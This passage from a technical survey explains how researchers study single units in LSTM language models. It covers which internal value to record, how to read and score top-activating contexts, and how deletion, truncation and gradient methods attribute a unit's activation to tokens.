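# Single-unit analysis of LSTM language models: what activates a unit and whether units form functional groups

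## LSTM units, their gates and which value to record

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from each element to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in 1997, and by the mid-2010s it was a standard tool for language modelling, machine translation and speech recognition. Its memory consists of units, from fewer than ten to a few thousand, and each unit stores a single number that changes as the network reads the text. Researchers use single-unit analysis to find out what makes one of those numbers rise or fall, whether the model's predictions depend on it, and whether some units work as a group.

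Interest in single units grew when researchers found units with recognisable behaviour in networks trained only to predict text. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, described units that switch on inside quotation marks. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracks the sentiment of a review. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found two units that carry the grammatical number of a subject forward to its verb. All of this work depends on the LSTM's equations and on which value in them the researcher chooses to record.

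### Predicting the next token

At each step, a language model takes in one token, updates its memory, and assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more likely next time. The training text has no labels marking quotations or grammatical subjects.

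Models differ in what they treat as a token. In a character-level model, each token is a single character, including spaces. The models that Karpathy and colleagues trained on *War and Peace* have a vocabulary of 87 characters. An analyst can feed such a model half a word and read off the probability of any ending, as *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) does. The word-level model of Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), has a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words in its training text, with one shared symbol for all rarer words. Radford and colleagues used bytes, which are equivalent to characters for plain English text. Token size matters when interpreting reports of how far back a unit's memory reaches, because ten tokens can be a whole clause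 in a word-level model but only two short words in a character-level model.

### How one unit updates

The equations below describe one unit of a standard LSTM layer. Capital letters stand for vectors. X_t is the input at token t, and H_(t−1) holds the hidden activations of every unit in the layer after the previous token.

```
i_t = σ(w_i · X_t + u_i · H_(t−1) + b_i)       input gate
f_t = σ(w_f · X_t + u_f · H_(t−1) + b_f)       forget gate
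o_t = σ(w_o · X_t + u_o · H_(t−1) + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(w_g · X_t + u_g · H_(t−1) + b_g)    candidate

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t                    cell state
h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)                            hidden activation
```

Each w and u is a list of learned weights, and each b is a learned constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

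The forget gate multiplies the unit's old cell state, which is its stored value, so the unit keeps that value when the gate is near 1 and loses it when the gate is near 0. The input gate sets how much of the candidate, the proposed new value, is added. The output gate then sets how much of the updated cell state, after tanh, the unit passes to the same layer at the next token, to the layer above, and, for the top layer, to the weights that produce the probabilities.

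Since i and g both stay below 1 in size, no single token can add as much as 1 to the size of c. A unit that starts from zero therefore needs at least three tokens to reach 2, though c has no fixed limit. All four sums include every hidden activation in the layer, so a unit's gates respond to much more than the unit's own past. In the Gulordava model, each layer has 650 units and receives 650 inputs from below, so each gate of each unit has 1,300 weights. The sums do not include c, so while its output gate stays closed, a unit can hold a large value for a long time with almost no effect on the rest of the model.

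### Cell state, hidden activation or gate

To find what triggers a unit, an analyst has to choose which value to record as its activation. The table shows a made-up unit over three tokens, starting from a cell state of 1.20. All values are rounded.

| Token | f | i | g | c | tanh(c) | o | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
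| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

At token 1, the unit updates its cell state to 0.95 × 1.20 + 0.90 × 0.95, or about 2, and the state then stays there. With a trigger threshold of 0.5, all three tokens pass by tanh(c), which is 0.964 at each. Only token 3 passes by h, which is 0.90 × 0.964 = 0.87 there and 0.05 × 0.964 = 0.05 at the other two. Only token 1 passes by the input gate. If token 1 is an opening quotation mark and token 3 is the last word of the quotation, an analyst who records tanh(c) will report a unit for quoted text, one who records h will report a unit for the ends of quotations, and one who records the input gate will report a detector of opening marks, though each will have described the recorded value correctly.

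The choice between c and tanh(c) matters less, since both put the contexts in the same order. But tanh compresses large values, turning cell states of 2 and 4 into 0.96 and 0.999, so averages and correlations can differ even where the ranking does not. Because h can never exceed tanh(c) in size, a large h guarantees a large cell state, but a small h can occur with a cell state of any size.

Published practice leans towards the cell state. Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by tanh(c), and Radford and colleagues also applied tanh to the cell state. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) presented *LSTMVis*, a visual tool that can display cell states, hidden activations or gates, and remarked that cell states were "easier to work with" in their experiments. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, compared cell states to measure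 how long units retain earlier context. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) instead normalises h for each unit and applies one threshold to all units. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for a single dimension of any component, gates included, so two papers about "neurons" in the same LSTM may analyse different values.

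*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) offers one direct comparison. It trained diagnostic classifiers, simple models that try to read a property off a vector of activations, to tell whether a sentence's main verb was singular or plural, using c, h and each of the three gates of the Gulordava model separately. On sentences where the language model itself preferred the right verb form, second-layer accuracy was 91% from c, 90% from h and 86 to 87% from the gates, against a chance level of 50%. In the first layer, the figures were 76%, 74% and 68 to 69%. Each classifier used all 650 units in a layer, so the result doesn't settle which value to record for a particular unit, but it makes it hard to argue that only c carries the information. It is better to choose based on the question being studied. The cell state shows what a unit retains, h shows what the other units receive,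 and the gates show when the unit writes, keeps or outputs information. Saving both c and h adds little overhead and prevents most of the misreadings above.

The sign of the recorded value also matters. The cell state and h can both be negative, and a cell state of −2 is as strong as one of +2. Lakretz and colleagues' unit for singular subjects stores "singular" as a value below −1. Its weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so the negative value raises the probability of a singular verb. A list of the unit's highest values would therefore miss the singular subjects. Which sign goes with which meaning is an accident of training. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains why for ordinary neurons with an odd activation function such as tanh. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, constant and outgoing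 weights leaves the function that the network computes unchanged. The same is true of an LSTM unit. Reversing the weights and constant of g changes the sign of c and h, and if every weight applied to h is also reversed, nothing downstream changes.

### Why single units are a reasonable place to start

Studying individual units rather than weighted combinations of them would be hard to justify in a purely linear network, because one could rotate the axes of the memory, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get identical predictions from different "units". *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) examines when analysis along the neuron axes is legitimate, and the answer depends on the nonlinear function, which acts on each coordinate separately. Tanh leaves very little freedom to change the axes. According to a classical result that *A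 Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates, the only invertible linear changes that commute with a coordinatewise tanh are reorderings and sign flips.

That result covers layers without gates. Gates supply a further argument. Suppose the model's real variable were the sum of two cell states, s = c₁ + c₂. Let the forget gate of unit 1 be fully open and that of unit 2 fully closed, with nothing new added to either cell. If both cell states are 1, s falls from 2 to 1. If they are 2 and 0, s stays at 2. The starting sum and the gates are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ. So s, unlike each cell state, has no forget gate of its own, and updating it requires knowing both c₁ and c₂. An LSTM needs an extra operation to mix coordinates inside its memory. *RotLSTM* (2021) adds one, a learned rotation of the cell state at every step.

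Experiments on other kinds of networks support this. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that randomly rotating a trained network's axes did damage that retraining could not undo, and that the error grew in later layers. The same experiments give no reason to expect neurons to match across models, because two trained networks resembled each other less, neuron for neuron, than two random ones did, except at the narrowest widths.

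A unit's number is only a label, so adjacent numbers do not imply that two units are related. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists the parameters that must be reordered together when LSTM units are renumbered: the weight rows and biases used to compute the units' gates and candidate values, and the weight columns applied to the units' outputs in the same layer and the next. Reordering all of these consistently leaves the model's accuracy unchanged.

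The gates act on units one by one, but this doesn't mean that each unit has a single meaning. Every gate and every output probability is computed from a weighted sum over the layer, which can pick up a pattern spread over hundreds of units as readily as the value of one. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), looking at individual neurons "will not be illuminating" if a network stores information along directions that don't line up with the axes. Sajjad and colleagues describe both "focused neurons", which learn one concept, and "group neurons", which represent one only in combination. They add that some neurons take on different roles in different contexts.

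Evidence from transformers, the architecture that replaced LSTMs in large systems, is mixed on whether single neurons are useful units of analysis. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), describes single neurons that respond to apparently unrelated inputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express activations in more interpretable terms. About a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement test. Transformer neurons carry no cell state from token to token, so neither finding transfers directly to LSTMs. Single units are a good place to start when analysing an LSTM, but that choice needs checking each time.

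### The models that recur

Much of the detailed evidence comes from a handful of trained networks. Besides those already mentioned, they include a character-level model from *Tabula nearly rasa* (Hahn and Baroni, 2019), which was trained on text without spaces, so its input did not mark word boundaries.

| Model | Token | Size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy and colleagues | character | 1 to 3 layers; 64 to 512 units in the one-layer versions | *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) or Linux source code (6.2 million), less held-out portions |
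| Radford and colleagues | byte | 1 layer of 4,096 units | 82 million Amazon reviews, 38 billion bytes |
| Gulordava and colleagues | word | 2 layers of 650 units | Wikipedia, from a 90-million-token sample |
| Hahn and Baroni | character | 3 layers of 1,024 units | Wikipedia, lower case, spaces removed |

The Radford model is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input changes how the previous hidden activations enter the gates. It took about a month to train on four GPUs. In the Gulordava model, Lakretz and colleagues number the first layer's units 1 to 650 and the second layer's 651 to 1300. Giulianelli and colleagues and Chien and colleagues studied the same network, so the three papers' results can be compared unit by unit, but they are weaker evidence about LSTMs in general than results from three different networks would be. Lakretz and colleagues did repeat their key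 findings in versions of the model with other random starting weights and other settings.

All of these are small by present standards. Large language models are now built on transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens directly, whereas an LSTM has to pack them into a memory of fixed size. Researchers still use LSTMs. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, trained a one-layer, 512-unit LSTM and a four-layer transformer to see which kinds of language each learns easily. Both did worse on English when its local word order was scrambled. On artificial languages generated by random finite-state automata, which are machines with a small fixed set of states, the LSTM came closer than the transformer to the true probabilities. The networks in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent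 Neural Networks*, which classify reviews, have between 8 and 128 units, few enough to inspect every one.

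## Finding the passages that activate a unit most

The most direct way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages where the unit's value is highest, called its top contexts. This method needs little compute and no labels, and it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. But it produces only a guess, and a short list of striking passages can make a poor guess look certain.

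### The procedure

1. Take text that the model did not see in training and split it into two parts, one for forming a description of the unit and one for testing it.
2. Run the text through the model and save the unit's cell state and hidden activation at every token.
3. Normalise each unit's values by subtracting the unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Rank the positions from highest to lowest.
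5. Remove near-duplicates, so that each passage appears only once.
6. Print each remaining position with the text before it, and mark the token at the peak.
7. Draw more passages from the middle and the bottom of the unit's range, and some at random.

Storage is rarely an obstacle. Saving two four-byte values per token for each of the Gulordava model's 1,300 units takes about 10 gigabytes per million words.

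Yova Kementchedjhieva and Adam Lopez, in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, fed the training data back into their model instead of using unseen text. A model may react differently to a passage it has partly memorised. Testing a description on different passages from those that suggested it matters more, because a description can fit the quirks of the passages it came from. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, advise keeping the two sets apart for this reason.

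Normalising lets the analyst apply one threshold to units with different ranges. It doesn't change the order of a unit's highest values, but it can change a ranking by absolute value. If a unit's mean is 1.5, subtracting it turns raw values of 3.0 and −1.0 into 1.5 and −2.5, which reverses their order. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez ranked by absolute value, which also finds units whose strongly negative values carry information, such as Lakretz and colleagues' unit for singular subjects. But if a unit's high and low values mean different things, the resulting list mixes the two or shows only the end with the larger absolute values. Printing separate lists of the highest and lowest values avoids both problems.

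Near-duplicates are a particular problem in LSTMs. A unit that holds its cell state through a quotation has a high value at every character of the quotation, so the twenty highest positions in the corpus may all come from one sentence. Keeping only the peak within each stretch of, say, 200 tokens fixes this. Copied text needs a separate check, because a licence notice repeated in hundreds of source files can fill the list by itself.

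The amount of preceding text to print depends on how long the unit's memory is, which the analyst doesn't yet know. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez printed up to 13 characters before each peak, which is enough to recognise the start of a suffix but not to see an opening quotation mark 200 characters back.

An LSTM also carries its state from one passage into the next unless the analyst resets it to zero. Without a reset, the cause of a high value may lie before the printed text, or even in an unrelated document. Resetting at every passage may make the first few values odd, because the zero state was rare in training, and it erases any record of a quotation that opened before the passage. For a model trained on a continuous stream of text, it seems best to carry the state through each document, reset between documents, and discard the first positions after each reset. A quick way to check any top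 context is to run the printed text alone from a zero state. If the unit's value drops sharply, the cause lies outside that text.

For the lower part of the range, sampling by value works better than sampling by rank. Most positions have activations close to the unit's usual value, so taking every thousandth position in the ranking gives mostly near-identical activations. Dividing the range into ten bands of equal width and printing five passages from each better shows what the unit does when it is only partly active.

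### Recognisable units in character-level models

Karpathy and colleagues looked for such units in their networks trained on *War and Peace* and on Linux source code. They printed running text and coloured each character by the value of one cell, rather than ranking passages. One cell tracked line length, starting high and falling slowly with each character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotations, the conditions of "if" statements, or strings and comments. Another grew stronger as the code's indentation deepened.

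The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although the training algorithm passed error signals back through at most 100. Training could therefore never directly reinforce the memory of an opening mark further back than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. They also found that their LSTM was better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters at predicting special characters that require long-range memory. This is good evidence that the network as a whole keeps older information, but it does not show that these particular cells produce the advantage.

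The paper presents the cells as "several examples" and doesn't report how many cells were interpretable, or how often the quotation cell missed a quotation or switched on outside one. This may be enough for the question it asked, which was whether ordinary training on real text could produce such cells. That was open at the time, and one clear case is enough to answer it. But the figures don't show how common these cells are. Unlike ranking, colouring a running text lets the reader see where the cell should have been on and wasn't, at least in the passages chosen for printing.

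Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained a model with one layer of 256 units on Wikipedia text. Using a procedure from Kádár and colleagues, they recorded the five inputs that produced the highest absolute activation in each unit. About 40 units, or 16%, showed patterns that looked meaningful to the human eye, and the paper describes three of them.

| Their name for the unit | How its five top contexts end |
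|---|---|
| Punctuation unit | (1936-1939) / in 1921. / 13, 1813. / in 1901. / (1993-1998) |
| Latinate suffix unit | inform / concentra / recrea / accommoda / introdu |
| Word unit | predictions / relativism / contributions / contract / connections |

The Latinate suffix unit peaks where "-ion" or one of its variants could come next, as in "information" or "introduction". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez read the punctuation unit as responding to closing punctuation, but in all five contexts listed the closing mark comes right after a year, so the unit could instead be responding to the ends of dates. One could choose between the two readings by checking the unit's value at full stops and brackets that follow ordinary words, but the list includes no such cases.

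They interpreted the word unit from a plot of its value over the text "its daily paper) grew accordingly", because the five contexts contain only long words and would not have been enough. The unit's value often peaks at the ends of words. It also peaks after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly", so the unit seems to pick out complete words even when more letters follow.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez concluded that the unit more plausibly marks the end of a familiar pattern than predicts a space. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in English, because a space usually follows a complete word. If the unit predicted spaces, its value should rise and fall with the probability the model gives to a space as the next character, but the correlation between the two was only 0.08 across the whole training set. The unit also did not peak at the closing bracket after "paper", although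 a space is very likely to follow a closing bracket.

The correlation is stronger evidence than the bracket, since it covers millions of characters and the bracket is a single case. Both count against the rival description, but neither measures how good the preferred one is. That would require knowing how many of the unit's peaks fall at the ends of words and how many word endings have no peak. A classifier that used the language model's weights to find boundaries inside words provides some indirect support. It scored 68.9 out of 100 where the first part could itself end a word, as in "drink+ing", and 27.6 where it could not, as in "dis+like", which is consistent with a model that tracks possible word endings. However, the classifier drew on the whole layer, so the result doesn't depend on the word unit in particular.

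### Precision and recall of a description

To measure how good a description is, an analyst has to count its failures as well as its successes. For example, an analyst might describe a hypothetical unit as "on inside quotations" and test this on a million characters.

| | Inside quotations | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit above threshold | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Unit below threshold | 7,000 | 973,000 | 980,000 |
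| Total | 25,000 | 975,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of the unit's active positions that lie inside quotations, here 18,000 out of 20,000, or 90%. Recall is the share of quoted positions at which the unit is active, here 18,000 out of 25,000, or 72%. The unit's top five passages all come from inside quotations, so they fit the description. But they don't show the 2,000 positions where something else activates the unit, or the 7,000 quoted characters where it stays below the threshold. The top five could look the same even if recall were only 10%.

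Five passages are also a weak test of precision. If the analyst drew five positions at random from the 20,000, all five would lie inside quotations 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With twenty positions, the figure falls to 12%. Reading more passages therefore helps, but only if they come from the whole active range, because the twenty passages with the highest activations may not include whatever activates the unit more weakly.

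Neighbouring positions in an LSTM are not independent, so the misses need a closer look. A unit with a recall of 72% could be unreliable, ignoring 28% of quotations altogether, or it could be slow, responding to every quotation but passing the threshold only after the first 28% of the characters. And if quotations average 100 characters, the 25,000 quoted positions come from only 250 quotations, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 25,000 independent positions. Counting whole quotations as well as characters therefore helps.

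Precision and recall can swap meanings between papers. Here the unit is the detector and the quotations are what it should detect. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they would call the 90% above recall and the 72% precision. Two common combined scores are the same under either convention. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.80 in the example. Intersection over union, the 18,000 shared positions divided by the 27,000 that are active, quoted or both, is 0.67. Plain accuracy is useless here because the description is right at 99.1% of positions, while predicting that the unit is never on would be right at 98%.

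Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 such scores using two tests. One randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, which makes a correct description too narrow. The other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A score that doesn't fall in both tests can't be relied on alone. In the quotation example, deleting half the labels would cut precision to about 45% but leave recall at about 72%. The overly broad description "on in any text" has a precision of 100% but a recall of 2%. Only five scores passed both tests: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Asking people whether a description fits the top passages is probably the most common check, but it did not pass because it measures only precision, which is 90% in the example.

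A short program can label every character as quoted or not, but many descriptions need a human reader, and then labelling errors become a problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that online raters mislabelled about 13% of images, even for unambiguous concepts. At that rate, a rater who went through the million characters above would correctly mark about 21,750 as quoted and wrongly mark about 126,750 others. Using several raters per item helps, and so does choosing the items well. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues sampled inputs more often where the neuron was active and an image model detected the concept, then gave each label less weight the more likely its input was to be sampled. This needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for similar accuracy. A simpler version that used only the neuron's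 activations did less well but still clearly beat uniform sampling. It would suit an LSTM analyst, who already has the activations.

### Patterns that come from the corpus or the reader

A description can score well and still be true only of the text the analyst used. The line-length counter is an obvious case, since an analyst could not find it in a corpus without line breaks. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a more troubling case in BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. For each sentence, they took one vector of 768 neurons from BERT's last layer. They then listed the sentences with the highest values for each neuron.

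The sentences that activated neuron 221 most differed by corpus. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported a historical event. In novels, they described characters pulling documents and other objects out of bags and pockets. Each list alone would have supported a confident description of the neuron. Across four corpora, the neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

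Annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sets were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all the neurons. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron was more meaningful than a random direction.

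Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in its activation space, and each corpus occupies its own region. The furthest sentences in almost any direction therefore tend to come from one neighbourhood and share a topic, whatever the direction encodes. A few unusual sentences added to the illusion, though it persisted without them. In the Quora corpus, the most isolated 1% of sentences filled 48% of the places on the neurons' lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared on 56 of the lists.

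Differences between annotators added to the problem. For 38% of the random sets, the two annotators disagreed about whether there was a pattern. Some annotators also saw far more patterns than others, with averages ranging from about 0.5 to more than 1.5 per set.

Some neurons did have stable meanings, but a list of top sentences was a poor way to find them. Within a single corpus, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a given neuron's value in roughly a quarter of cases. In about 2% of cases, it did so in all four corpora, far more than chance would produce.

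The study used sentence-level vectors from a transformer. An LSTM's token-by-token cell states may behave differently, but the same precautions apply. One is to repeat the ranking on at least one corpus of a different kind. An alternative that takes less work is to use a mixed corpus and check where the top passages come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and reported that every set of top prompts drew on at least two of them. This is a weaker safeguard, because a neuron could pass the check and still behave differently in a third dataset.

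Another precaution is to mix the unit's top passages with random passages and the top passages for random directions, which are random combinations of cell states, and to judge them all without knowing which is which. The random directions are especially useful for an LSTM because its gates act on each unit separately. If this makes single units meaningful, their top passages should be easier to describe than those for random directions. If they aren't, the descriptions deserve much less trust.

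### Automated descriptions

Reading passages for every unit by hand is slow, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly given the job to large language models. The standard procedure comes from OpenAI. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) reports that OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the training data through GPT-2 XL, a transformer, and picked the five with the highest activation for each neuron. GPT-4 used those excerpts and their activation values to write a short description of the neuron. A language model then predicted the neuron's activation at each token from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values.

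Most of the scores were poor. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* reports that only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8. It also points out that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at guessing patterns rather than the quality of the description. The OpenAI score used a mixture of top and random excerpts. Oikarinen and colleagues object that correlation fails their tests when the sample is biased in this way, though it passes on the full data.

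In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) described each neuron with a graph instead of a sentence. They built each graph from ten of the neuron's top twenty passages, recording which tokens activate the neuron and which earlier tokens have to be present. A program can then apply the graph to new text. On the other ten passages, neurons in the first of six layers fired at 67% of the tokens where the graph predicted they would, and the graph predicted 84% of the actual firings. In the last layer, these figures fell to 38% and 68%. The test passages were also among each neuron's top twenty, and the model was a transformer designed to have interpretable neurons, so the graphs would probably do worse on ordinary neurons and ordinary text.

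*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one neuron has one meaning. It has a language model list every plausible trigger in a neuron's top passages, break the list into single conditions, and group similar ones. It then rewrites each group's description several times, using the description's prediction score as feedback. It found between two and six groups per neuron on average, depending on the model and layer. Average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across three transformers, and the rewriting contributed about 0.05 to 0.10 of that. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation in a neuron's activity, even though each description had to cover only its own group of passages.

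A single score of this kind may also mean little. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored the same features, taken from sparse autoencoders trained on two transformers, while changing one step of the procedure at a time. Rewording a description made little difference to its prediction score. But when they drew a new random set of example passages from the same corpus, the scores changed so much that their reliability was about zero in both models, on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Averages over many features were much steadier, so the problem matters less for comparing whole models than for describing a single unit such as unit 221. For a single unit, it is sensible to score the description on several separate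 draws and report the spread.

We found no work that applies these methods to an LSTM language model, but some may exist. The survey's comparison of methods lists only transformers. In principle, the methods could be applied to an LSTM, since the language model that writes the description needs only passages and activation values. However, the usual excerpt of 64 tokens would be too short for a character-level LSTM, where it covers only about a dozen words. Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell would be on throughout such an excerpt, with no quotation mark in the text to explain why. The excerpts would need to be several hundred characters long and start before the unit switches on for the describing model to have a fair chance of finding the cause.

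## Finding which tokens cause the activation

A top passage shows where a unit peaks, but the peak may depend on tokens that came much earlier. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, plotted a unit that rose a little at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". All of its top 20 five-word contexts contained more than one food. An analyst who looked only at the peak would report that the unit responds to food words and miss the role of the earlier food. To find out which tokens matter, the analyst has to change the text and rerun the model, or trace the activation back through the model's equations.

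In the formulas below, a(S) is the unit's recorded value at the last token of a passage S. If the unit's informative values are negative, the analyst should reverse their sign first.

### Deleting or replacing a token

The simplest test is to remove one token, or put another in its place, and measure how far the value falls.

```
deletion score of token j    = a(S) − a(S without token j)
replacement score of token j = a(S) − average of a(S with w in place of token j)
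```

The average runs over a set of substitutes w. Deletion is easier because it needs no substitutes, but it can mislead in two ways. Suppose a unit stores a high cell state after a plural subject, and the analyst records the unit at the word "gate".

| Text | Change | Cell state at "gate" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two dogs near the gate | none | 2.0 | |
| The dogs near the gate | delete "two" | 1.9 | 0.1 |
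| The two near the gate | delete "dogs" | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| The two dogs the gate | delete "near" | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| The two dogs behind the gate | replace "near" | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| The one dog near the gate | replace "two" and "dogs" | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The plural words "two" and "dogs" matter to the activation, but deleting them one at a time hides this because they carry the same information. Deleting either one has little effect, and the activation collapses only when both change. Deleting "near" lowers the activation because it changes the sentence structure. The resulting string reads like the start of a relative clause, as in "the two dogs the gate keeps out", so the model treats "the gate" as a new, singular subject. Replacing "near" with "behind" keeps the structure and shows that the word itself is irrelevant.

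A weakness of replacement is that the result depends on the substitutes. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), which studied a transformer, used gradients to pick 32 candidate substitutes for each position and recorded the largest and smallest fall in activation. If even the smallest fall is large, none of the candidates can replace the token and keep the activation high. If only the largest fall is large, some candidates can, and these are a useful clue to what the unit detects.

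Testing pairs of tokens would detect redundancy, but a passage of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs. Changing whole phrases takes fewer tests. In a character-level model, changing whole words is better even if computation is not a concern, because deleting one letter mostly tests how the unit reacts to spelling mistakes.

### Omission scores

The best-known use of deletion on recurrent language models is in Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), the journal version of *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs) instead of LSTMs. GRUs are simpler, with two gates and no separate cell state. One network, Imaginet, has two GRU pathways that share word vectors. The visual pathway reads an image caption and predicts features of the picture, and the textual pathway predicts the caption's next word. For comparison, they trained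 a GRU language model on the captions alone.

Their omission score measures how much the network's state at the end of the sentence changes when one word is missing.

```
omission(i, S) = 1 − cosine(h_end(S), h_end(S without word i))
```

In the visual pathway, nouns had the highest scores, followed by adjectives and then verbs, while most function words scored low. The language models' scores were spread more evenly. The textual pathway was more sensitive than the visual pathway to determiners, pronouns, prepositions and finite verbs, which makes sense because it has to predict the next word, not the picture.

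Kádár and colleagues then tested how well simple facts about a word predict its omission score. For the standalone language model, the word's identity explained 36% of the variation. Adding its position raised this to 59%, while adding its grammatical function instead raised it only to 42%. They had expected position to matter, because a language model relies most on recent words and the score compares states at the end of the sentence. An early word can therefore score low because its effect has faded by then, so an analyst who wants to explain a peak should compare values at the peak.

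Grammatical function mattered slightly more than position in the visual pathway (52% against 51%, starting from 49%). Words such as "dog" and "laptop" scored high as subjects and low as the second member of a conjunction, the role "baby" has in "A cow and its baby eating grass". Kádár and colleagues suggest that the second member shares its contribution with the first. If so, this is the same redundancy problem as in the invented sentence, and the low score doesn't show that the network ignored the word.

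The omission score also measures change in the whole state vector. One unit among a thousand could drop to zero with little effect on the cosine, so for single-unit work a better measure is the difference in that unit's value with and without the token.

The same study also examined single units through the contexts that activated them most. It measured how much information each unit's activation carried about the last one to three words and their grammatical relations. Units in the textual pathway were more closely tied to grammatical relations than those in the visual pathway. In the standalone model, the unit most strongly associated with three-word grammatical patterns peaked on "people sitting in", "purses sitting on" and "cookie attached to". These look like a noun, a participle and a preposition, but we can't tell from the list whether strong activation requires all three. Replacing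 "people" with a verb, or "in" with a noun, would help test this.

### Shortening the context from the left

Deletion tests whether a token is necessary for the activation, while truncation shows how much recent text is enough to produce it. The analyst runs the model on the last token alone, then on the last two, and so on, until the unit's activation returns to its original value.

```
m* = the smallest m such that a(last m tokens of S) ≥ 0.9 a(S),
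     and the same holds for every longer context
```

The choice of 0.9 is arbitrary. The second condition is needed because the value may pass the threshold, fall below it as more text is included, and pass it again. In the invented sentence, "near the gate" alone might give 0.1 and "dogs near the gate" 1.9, so m* is 4. This correctly identifies "dogs" as the cause but doesn't show that "two" would also have activated the unit. Truncation finds the nearest sufficient cause, and some of the tokens it keeps may still be irrelevant. It works best as a first step that reduces a long passage to a few tokens, which the analyst can then replace one by one.

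The analyst also has to choose the model's starting state for each shortened text. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, got better results when they started the Gulordava model from the state it reaches after a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker than when they started it from all zeros. The analyst could also put unrelated text before the shortened text, an idea Chien and colleagues use to measure how long a unit's memory lasts.

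### Gradients

A gradient gives a score for every token from a single forward and backward pass. The usual score for token j is the dot product of its vector x_j and the gradient of the unit's value with respect to x_j.

```
gradient score of token j = x_j · ∂a(S)/∂x_j
```

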